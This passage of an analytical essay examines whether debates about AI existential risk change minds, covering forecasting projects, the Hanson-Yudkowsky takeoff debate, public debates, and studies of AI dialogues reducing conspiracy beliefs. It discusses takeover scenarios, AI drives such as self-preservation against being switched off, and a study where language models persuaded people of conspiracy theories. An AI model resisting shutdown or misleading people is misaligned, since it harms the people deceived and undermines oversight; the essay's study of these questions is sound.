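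One reader of the institute's summary broadly shared the concerned group's probabilities for extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction about five times less likely, and found the focus on extinction misleading. The choice of outcome explains only part of the gap between the groups, though. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median was still 1% and the concerned group's was 32%.

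Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics expected that a long tail of tasks would still need people, as with self-driving cars, and that robotics would progress slowly. They also gave a 20% chance that society would develop AI this capable but not deploy it widely.

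The question of whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 showed how much people disagreed within each camp. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four thought it irrelevant. If it happened, Vincent, who was in the concerned group, would raise the estimated risk to 60% because such growth would require very powerful AI. Stella, in the same group, would lower it to 1% because people would first have had to learn to control that AI.

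### Different views of how the world works

The last explanation is that the groups disagreed about more than AI. Skeptics tended to think that the world changes slowly and that theories about it usually turn out wrong. Concerned participants put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps, and noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. One of them, Teshi, described the difference as a choice of default. Skeptics ask what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply the probabilities of the steps, and get a low probability of extinction, while concerned participants ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive and get a low probability of survival.

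This plausibly explains why people who could summarize each other's arguments remained unmoved by them. But it has less direct evidence than the other explanations, because the researchers drew it from themes in the discussions and did not measure anyone's worldview. It also does not make the disagreement a clash of hinge commitments, because the median skeptic would become ten times as worried if METR reported the three dangerous capabilities. These skeptics accept some evidence, but they want to see it in the world before they give much weight to the theory.

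### A small and unusual sample

The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the results are weak evidence of how a typical expert would respond to eight weeks of argument. That choice could have made the participants either more or less likely to change their forecasts. People with extreme forecasts often drift back toward the middle when someone asks them again, which makes the lack of movement more striking. But these participants also had unusually well-developed views, and such people may be the hardest to persuade.

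The project had no comparison group that made forecasts without arguing, so it cannot separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news, and AI was constantly in the headlines that spring. The discussions may account for only part of the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20%.

Open Philanthropy's role is another reason for caution. It paid for the project, its staff recommended participants and reading material, and panels of its researchers were to settle disputed answers to some of the questions. This may have tilted the project toward the concerned side, but that side's members still changed their views more than the skeptics did.

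The conditional forecasts are less reliable than the overall ones. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030. After an hour's thought about essentially the same question, the median was 17%. The ranking of most questions is also largely noise because each group had only 11 people, although the top few questions stayed near the top when the researchers repeatedly resampled the participants.

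The project's peer-reviewed paper, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, covers two studies and appeared in the journal Risk Analysis in December 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the paper's subtitle is "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration", whereas the stated aim of the 2024 report was to explore the "potential and pitfalls" of such collaboration.

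### How have the forecasts turned out?

The participants' short-term forecasts about AI have generally been too cautious. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected an AI to first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. A year later, AFP reported that two Chinese companies had announced perfect scores.

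The Olympiad was not the only miss. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that occurred. All 11 skeptics in the 2023 project came from that tournament. Their record is a good reason to doubt their timelines for AI, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because they could still be right that AI won't kill everyone even if they are wrong about how fast it will improve.

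One of the 2023 questions now appears to have an answer. It asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and mathematicians proved it with AI in November 2026. A panel would still have to confirm that AI supplied the key pieces of the proof. The skeptics had given a 20% chance that AI would solve one of these problems in time, and the concerned group had given 10%.

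Participants expected the proof to have little effect on their views on risk, even though it would astonish mathematicians. If it was produced, the median skeptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, exactly where the two groups ended the project.

The METR question may not be resolved until the end of 2030, and the answer may be contentious. Some skeptics thought a model could meet the criteria in an underwhelming way. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong thought one criterion was much harder than the others, because leading models run on specialized hardware and the task would take a team of human engineers. Several other questions, including whether the tournament's superforecasters will put the risk at 5% or more, depend on surveys planned for 2030.

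Nobody appears to have published a new survey of the 22 participants. One would be useful because they did not always predict their own reactions well. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely change their forecasts, but several lowered their forecasts within weeks because governments had started taking notice.

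## What did public debates and written exchanges about AI risk change?

The participants in the 2023 project argued in private, with moderators, and gave forecasts before and after. Most arguments about AI risk appear on blogs, in chat transcripts or on stage, where it is harder to tell whether anyone changed their mind. A few are documented well enough to try to judge whether anyone did.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on how fast AI would take off

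In late 2008, Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that a single project would overtake the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". They argued in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected AI to change the world enormously. Hanson thought historical trends pointed to a transition sometime in the next century to economic growth hundreds of times faster than today's. He expected this growth to spread across an economy of developers who traded with and copied each other. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful, perhaps within weeks, mostly by redesigning itself.

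Hanson's favorite historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools to help them build better computer tools, and who demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing in 1968. Engelbart had an excellent head start, but he lost most of his funding a few years later and never gained a dominant position. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky's favorite example was the human brain, which is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and similar in design, but vastly more powerful.

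After a month, Hanson suspected that the dispute came down to how much of an AI's power depends on its basic architecture, and how quickly people can find architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough. He and Yudkowsky could not agree on what would count as evidence about this crux. Hanson trusted models of economic growth that specialists had tested over decades, and complained that Yudkowsky's abstractions were "unvetted". Yudkowsky replied that the specialists had studied only humans. The two men considered asking Garrett Jones, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, to referee. Yudkowsky first wanted to know whether Jones had already discussed the issue with Hanson, and Jones had in fact read Hanson's paper on the subject and liked it.

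Hanson and Yudkowsky also had different ideas of a neutral starting point. Hanson found it incredible that an AI could take over within weeks. Yudkowsky answered that a week seems short only to humans. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10^15 operations in a week and 10^19 in a century, only four powers of ten apart, so he argued that an AI that took off at all would probably do so in less than a week or more than a century. As with the factory's square tiles, an assumption that is neutral on one scale is not neutral on another. Yudkowsky admitted that this version of his argument was naive. Hanson said he felt like the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is.

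Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky changed his conclusion, but they corrected some misunderstandings. Near the end, Hanson described Yudkowsky as predicting growth of 20 orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that he meant some years of work to reach a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude, then more. Even a two-year takeoff would be fast enough for his argument. He eventually listed his positions without defending them, because the two could not discuss his reasons until Hanson knew what he believed. By then, Yudkowsky had written that both felt burned by the conversation and that he doubted they would finish it.

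Both knew Aumann's theorem, and Yudkowsky tried to explain how people who know it can still disagree. Suppose Alice has evidence that a fair coin landed heads, which she rates at 4 to 1 after allowing for her own biases. She tells Bob she is 80% confident of heads, and he answers 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If Bob accepted her 4 to 1, he must have separate evidence of 12 to 1 for tails, and she should move to 25% too. But if he trusted her less and counted her evidence as only 2 to 1, his own evidence is 6 to 1 for tails. If Alice thinks he was wrong to discount her evidence, she will combine her 4 to 1 for heads with his 6 to 1 for tails and stop at 40%. (Yudkowsky's post gives 57%, which does not follow from these figures.) To agree, they would then have to settle how far Bob should trust Alice, and Yudkowsky thought that arguments about this trail off into "psychoanalysis and noise".

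The debate continued for years. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a short overview by Dai and Crowley, lists a live rematch in 2011 and another post by Hanson in 2014.

### Looking for a prediction to disagree about

In late 2021, Yudkowsky had long written conversations with other researchers who worry about AI risk. He and Richard Ngo discussed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself, and consequentialism, which here means choosing actions for their results. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky thought these abstractions were useful and applied to the real world, while Ngo thought they were wrong, or at least messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed. They also argued about how people should reason in such situations, much as Yudkowsky and Hanson had 13 years earlier.

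Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wanted to find something he and Yudkowsky could bet on. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful, so that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected AI to have little effect on economic growth until one system suddenly became powerful enough to kill everyone. These views differ enormously about the eventual outcome but much less about the next few years. When Christiano asked for predictions, Yudkowsky said his confident ones were about what happens after AI has far surpassed humans.

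Yudkowsky named some events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the economy doubling in four years or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth. But Yudkowsky could win that bet only once the world was too close to ending for four more years of growth, when the winnings would be of little use to him.

In an informal poll, 35 readers rated their agreement on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky), and the average rose from 5.2 to 6.1 after they read one of the conversations. The shift might reflect the strength of Yudkowsky's arguments or their number, since he argued at length while Christiano mostly tried to agree on a bet. One reader suggested that people predictably move toward whatever position they have just read a case for. A rational reader would allow for this in advance, as the random-walk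 test requires.

### What did the Olympiad wager settle?

After many hours, Christiano and Yudkowsky found one prediction on which they clearly differed. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%.

Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out in advance what the result would mean. Treating Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, the likelihood ratios are

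AI wins gold: 16% / 8% = 2 in Yudkowsky's favor

AI does not: 92% / 84% ≈ 1.1 in Christiano's favor

An onlooker who started at 50% on each man having the better model of AI would therefore move to 67% for Yudkowsky after a win, or 52% for Christiano after a failure. Even these shifts are probably too large, because the onlooker would be assuming that each man's number accurately represented his worldview, when each had thought about the question for a few hours at most. One commenter would have shifted the odds by only about 5% after a win.

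Christiano also predicted how his own views would change. If an AI won and he lost the bet, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Since he gave an AI win only an 8% chance, to be consistent he would have had to lower them much less if the AI failed, to about 23.7% and 28.3%.

Christiano lost when AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Some confusion remained about whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of the year. He said on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he hoped to settle on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

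The result did much less to settle the underlying argument. Christiano had warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence or on whether progress is smooth in areas that attract heavy investment. He had also said he would update less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, and the 2025 systems solved five of the six problems. Epoch AI (2025) noted that the contest had one hard problem that year instead of the usual two, and that it was exceptionally hard. The medals therefore showed only that AI's ability lay somewhere between "medium" and "brutal". One commenter admitted losing track of which views had produced the disagreement.

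### What do audience votes measure?

On June 22, 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements.

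Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed that AI poses an existential threat and 33% disagreed, and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. The first result announced afterwards was 61% to 39%, which the organizers later corrected to 64% to 36%. The skeptics won because they had gained votes.

It is unclear whether the debates and written exchanges persuaded anyone. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, explains that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organizers collected votes by email, and outsiders don't know how many people replied. Von Wendt openly sides with Bengio and Tegmark, but his objection is good. At the 2011 rematch between Hanson and Yudkowsky, the audience voted 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky beforehand and 33 to 32 for Hanson afterwards. The second count had 20 fewer votes, a drop far larger than Hanson's one-vote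 margin.

Hanson played down his win, remarking that contrarians usually win such debates. This can be expected when the audience starts out lopsided, because the majority has more people who might switch. Suppose 9% of the people on each side of the Munk audience switched. About six percentage points would leave the majority and three would join it, for a final result of 64% to 36%. That matches the official tally, so the debate could have been equally persuasive in both directions even though the skeptics won.

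Even an accurate vote count would miss most changes of opinion. Someone whose confidence falls from 90% to 55% may vote the same way twice, even though a fall from 51% to 49% may switch another person's vote. Voters may also disagree about how probable a catastrophe must be to count as a threat. Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping us out.

The two skeptics disagreed with each other. LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible and that people would make it docile, whereas Mitchell did not expect it in the foreseeable future. Someone could vote no because of either argument while rejecting the other. Von Wendt got Bengio's position wrong at first, reporting that Bengio gave a 10% to 50% chance of an existential catastrophe. Bengio explained in a comment that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

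Another commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but still moved toward Bengio, mostly because the commenter already knew everything the skeptics said. A Bayesian should respond to familiar arguments this way, but the vote would not have shown it.

### How much depends on what people have already heard?

A more informative survey comes from a Harvard event on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

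*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 attendees who completed a survey before and after the event. The attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, but this overstates the change because the ranges are wide and 61% of people chose the same one both times. The average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

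| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing at all.)

Before the event, the groups gave similar estimates. Afterwards, people who knew less about the subject tended to give higher ones, so the event created a disagreement. This pattern makes sense if people respond mainly to arguments that are new to them. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, too few to show that experts generally become less worried.

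Other explanations are possible. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to give higher estimates after hearing Soares argue that AI could kill everyone, and newcomers may feel this more strongly than people with settled views. Attendees also rated their prior familiarity only after the event, and those who had just learned a lot might have rated it lower as a result. The audience had chosen to attend and started out far more worried than most AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. Because the second survey came straight after the event, it cannot show whether the changes lasted.

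After an hour of argument, mostly from one speaker, average confidence also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. It rose most among people who had heard only a little about AI risk beforehand, and they also became more worried.

### What the authors of two opposing forecasts agreed on

Two widely read essays from April 2025 described very different futures. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, described AI that automates its own development and rapidly becomes superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicted that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a two-day workshop that July, people from both sides looked for near-term predictions they strongly disagreed about, and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which the others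 revised until it represented their views.

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025) lists 11 points on which the two groups agree. One is that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and cheaper. Another is that the world would not be normal at all if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. The groups disagree mainly about how likely that is, so in this respect they resemble two people with different priors who interpret evidence alike. But they also disagree about whether AI that automates AI research would improve explosively or would still have to wait for slow feedback from the real world.

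The statement mostly revealed existing agreement. The three *AI 2027* authors had moved their median dates for strong AGI from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033, but they attributed this to events and a better forecasting model, not to Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views, and why people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand the other.

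The groups found it easier to agree about policy. Both want independent audits of AI developers, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Both think AI should not control critical systems and that a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous. They could therefore stop arguing about dates and still campaign for the same laws.

Two other publications also emphasize what people should do. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn polarized debates into work on concrete strategies. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, call for preparation for an economic transformation that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. Neither records opponents changing their minds, but the second shows that concern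 about rapid change extends well beyond the *AI 2027* team.

The two groups' agreement about the near future did not make their forecasts accurate. Their joint statement predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That prediction looks too cautious, because four months after the statement appeared, Kestin and Soares could already cite novel contributions by AI to theoretical physics. If both groups were equally confident in the prediction, its failure would not favor either of them. But the *AI 2027* group said it only barely agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, so faster progress than both groups expected counts somewhat in its favor.

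## What separates a productive exchange from a futile one?

The exchange between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* did not change either side's forecasts, but it produced 11 points that both could endorse. Someone who cares only about convergence would call that a failure. Others would call an exchange productive if the two sides came to understand each other, if they agreed on a test whose result would favor one of them, or if the audience learned something.

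Convergence is the easiest of these to measure, but it can mislead. Two people who respond perfectly to the same evidence can end up further apart in percentage points, and people can converge on something false.

The AI risk exchanges did best at mutual understanding and worst at finding useful tests:

| Exchange | Did views converge? | Did the sides understand each other? | Did they agree on a test? | What did onlookers get? |
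| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 | No | Partly, after a month | No | A long public record |
| Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021–22 | No sign of it | Partly | One wager, with little bearing on the dispute | Readers of one conversation moved toward Yudkowsky |
| Forecasting project, 2023 | Slightly, often because of the news | Mostly | Several, all weak | A detailed map of the disagreement |
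| Munk debate, 2023 | No sign of it | Unknown | No | A small shift in an unreliable vote |
| *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025 | Not on dates | Well enough to write a joint statement | No | A list of shared positions |
| Harvard event, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | No | Those who had heard only a little raised their estimates by 12 points |

The last column is the hardest to judge. Listeners at Harvard changed their estimates, but that does not prove the new ones were more accurate.

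### What do the two sides disagree about?

The kind of claim in dispute may make tests hard to find. Koçak, Puranam and Truong investigate this in the September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree*, which covers the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. They used language models to break down guests' arguments about AI's risks into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises. Two models did each task separately, and a third combined their answers.

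For existential risk, the models compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, for a total of 9,182 pairs. In 82% of the pairs, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The models then looked for contradictions between the two arguments. Some contradictions would disappear if the speakers settled a more basic one, so the researchers focused on these basic contradictions, which they call roots.

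| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used such premises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal belief | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the remaining 4% or so. Speakers appealed to current facts more than to anything else, but clashed over them only half as often as we would expect if every kind of premise were equally contentious. They clashed over forecasts more than twice as often as expected.

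Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are a typical pair. Both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and thinks many well-behaved AI systems could restrain one that goes wrong. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep modifying themselves, and thinks humanity would get no second chance after an existential failure. Their disagreement about whether safety measures can keep pace leads to four others.

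More data on loneliness would not settle one disagreement about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, cited measurements showing that it made people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements, but questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner was the kind of good that mattered.

The analysis also casts doubt on one explanation for the disagreement over AI risk, namely that skeptics distrust arguments with many theoretical steps, as those in the 2023 project did. On the podcast, arguments for pessimistic conclusions were hardly longer than arguments for optimistic ones, averaging 5.85 premises against 5.47.

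Most of the paired speakers never argued with each other, and they might have cleared up some of the contradictions if they had. Speakers also left 43% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer many of the premises that would reveal a moral disagreement. Two people checked the models' work for 30 speakers. The researchers point out that the 2023 project also found little moral conflict, which is reassuring because its participants had eight weeks to bring it up.

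Koçak and colleagues suggest that people can narrow causal disagreements through research and update their forecasts as evidence accumulates. This is right in principle, but many forecasts about extinction concern systems that nobody has built yet, so evidence that could settle the dispute might not arrive for decades. Even the best question in the 2023 project would have removed only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement.

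### How many experts have heard the arguments?

Some AI experts may disagree simply because they don't know each other's arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a tool under its users' control, and tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People in the other expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3 on the claim that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while academics averaged 2.9.

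The survey also covered instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The idea is central to the case for concern, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. (This contradicts the abstract's figure that only 21% had heard of it.) The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas, while the most concerned knew slightly less than others about standard machine learning.

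This does not show that unfamiliarity causes a lack of concern, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about the risks. The sample is also weak, since only 10% of the people invited took part and most of the ten or so safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

Still, the result fits the Harvard event, where the people who had heard only a little about AI risk changed their views the most. It does not explain the 2023 project, in which the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the subject. Two experts chosen at random could therefore have a much more productive argument than the most prominent people on each side, because the two experts would have more to tell each other.

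### Do joint experiments change scientists' minds?

Scientists with rival theories sometimes run an adversarial collaboration, in which they design an experiment together and agree beforehand on what the results would mean. This avoids the problem Hanson and Yudkowsky had when they could not agree on what counted as evidence.

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, 34% reported shifting their beliefs. None of the scholars said the results had favored their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. One participant said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." A moderator of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind completely, but thought the results had not called for it, because they tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating.

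The scholars did find the projects worthwhile. Twenty-seven of the 29 would consider doing another, and none rated the resulting research below their usual standard. One team discovered that its results contradicted the existing theory partly because of its own choice of analysis. However, nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied to the survey, so it probably makes the method look better than it is. Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) argues that these projects do not overcome people's biases and that the two sides often agree only that more research is needed.

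A test of two theories of consciousness shows how much a well-designed collaboration can achieve. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central role. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find that ability mainly toward the back of the brain. Before the experiment, supporters of both theories and neutral researchers wrote down predictions and the criteria for passing and failing. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports brain recordings from 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters. Only neutral teams collected and analyzed the data.

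Both theories made some correct predictions, and both failed on important ones. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity both when an image appeared and when it disappeared, but the researchers generally found none at the disappearance. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized while a person saw the image, but they did not.

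The dispute continued anyway. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper on how researchers measure consciousness, the group declined to give a verdict, and supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. Ferrante and colleagues had anticipated this kind of response. Their experiment tested each theory's predictions about where and when brain activity occurs, which a theorist can revise while keeping the theory's mathematical or computational core.

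A joint experiment on theories of consciousness needs a prediction from every theory, and Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, warn that this can lead researchers to settle for testing peripheral predictions. Christiano and Yudkowsky's Olympiad wager had the same weakness. Robinson's group is instead running several experiments, each mainly testing one theory. Each theory's leader has also stated in advance how confident they are in every prediction, so a failed prediction counts for more if they were sure of it.

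Scientists can converge when an experiment directly measures what they disagree about. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues brought together two camps who studied how people judge the makeup of a crowd. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, but the camps disagreed about whether they do so even more when the faces also belong to a minority in their own community. The researchers used language models to organize the competing claims and suggest experiments, then refined the suggestions into two experiments. These found the extra overestimation, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

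Mellers and colleagues did not compare their method with a collaboration without AI, so it is unclear how much the AI models helped. The narrow question probably helped more. Unlike the consciousness researchers, neither camp had to infer a theory of the mind from the result.

### Can evidence change a conspiracy believer's mind?

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that a short conversation with a language model often weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Such beliefs seem especially hard to change through argument, since a believer can treat any evidence against the theory as part of the cover-up.

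In one study, Americans described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their explanation and instructed to talk them out of it. Others discussed an unrelated topic with the same model. The conversations had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes on average.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among those who did not. About 27% of those who discussed it ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the others. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. The effect had not faded when the researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months. People who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview moved less, by about 6 points.

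These figures come from the original paper, and some will change slightly. In June 2026, *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the public data contained stray rows. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September, covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The data still show a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

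In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether the conversations worked because people find it easier to back down in front of a machine. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and the label made no significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5. Every participant had a debunking conversation, so a little of the drop may be drift that occurs whenever people rate a strong belief twice. In the 2024 experiments, belief fell by 1% to 3% even among people who had discussed something else.

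Facts seem to have caused most of the change in belief. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations that appealed to a person's values worked no better than those that focused on information, and the firmest believers changed their views the most. In *Just the facts*, a 2025 preprint, researchers tested eight versions of the debunking conversation with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them.

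A change of mind is poor evidence that a conversation was productive, because a conversation can also easily change someone's mind in the wrong direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Belief rose substantially when a model promoted the theory, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the misleading model as more informative and more collaborative. Instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to mislead, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief.

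### Why did those beliefs move more than forecasts of AI risk?

An exchange can look futile partly because equally strong evidence moves a very low probability by so few percentage points that it seems not to have changed. The reported percentages imply that average belief in the first conspiracy experiment fell from about 82 to 65. If we treat these ratings as probabilities, the odds fell by a factor of about 2.5. Equally strong evidence against an AI catastrophe would lower the concerned researcher's estimate from 20% to 9%. Equally strong evidence for one would raise the skeptic's estimate only from 0.12% to 0.3%.

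On the same measure, the concerned group's median in the 2023 project moved by a factor of 1.3 and the skeptics' by 1.2. The forecasters still moved less in eight weeks than the conspiracy believers did in eight minutes, but the difference is much smaller than it looks in percentage points.

The available evidence was also different. Most conspiracy theories concern events that have already happened, and official records, engineering reports and eyewitness accounts often bear on them. A language model can use these to answer the particular point that convinced a believer, who may never have heard the answer. By the end of the 2023 project, the skeptics had heard most of the concerned side's arguments, and nobody could yet check predictions about 2100.

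The conspiracy conversations were one-sided as well. GPT-4 Turbo could draw on far more information than the typical participant and had no opinion at stake. In the AI risk exchanges, both sides had well-informed advocates who could answer each other. If someone hears an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 and then a rebuttal with a ratio of 1/3, their probability should end up where it began. So when people don't change their minds, it may be because they listened carefully to two good cases.

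Social pressure is another possible explanation. The experiment with the "expert" label is only limited evidence against it, because it is much easier to tell a stranger online that you were wrong about the moon landing than to tell your colleagues you were wrong about the subject you work on.

### Looking for a double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, promotes a technique called double crux. Each person looks for a claim their position on the main question depends on, meaning they would change their position if they changed their mind about the claim. If both positions depend on the same claim, and the two people disagree about it, they can investigate that claim instead of arguing about the main question.

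Suppose one doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that a drug works and another thinks there is a 30% chance. Both would say 80% if they knew an earlier trial was sound, and 20% if they knew it was not. They disagree only about the trial. The first doctor thinks it is 67% likely to have been sound, and the second thinks it is 17% likely. If they can find out whether it was sound, they will agree about the drug.

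The skeptic and the concerned researcher cannot expect to find a crux this good, because the skeptic's low starting forecast limits the search, as it limited the 2023 questions. If a claim would raise that forecast from 0.12% to 20%, the skeptic can give it at most a 0.6% chance of being true, and will probably see little reason to spend a month investigating it.

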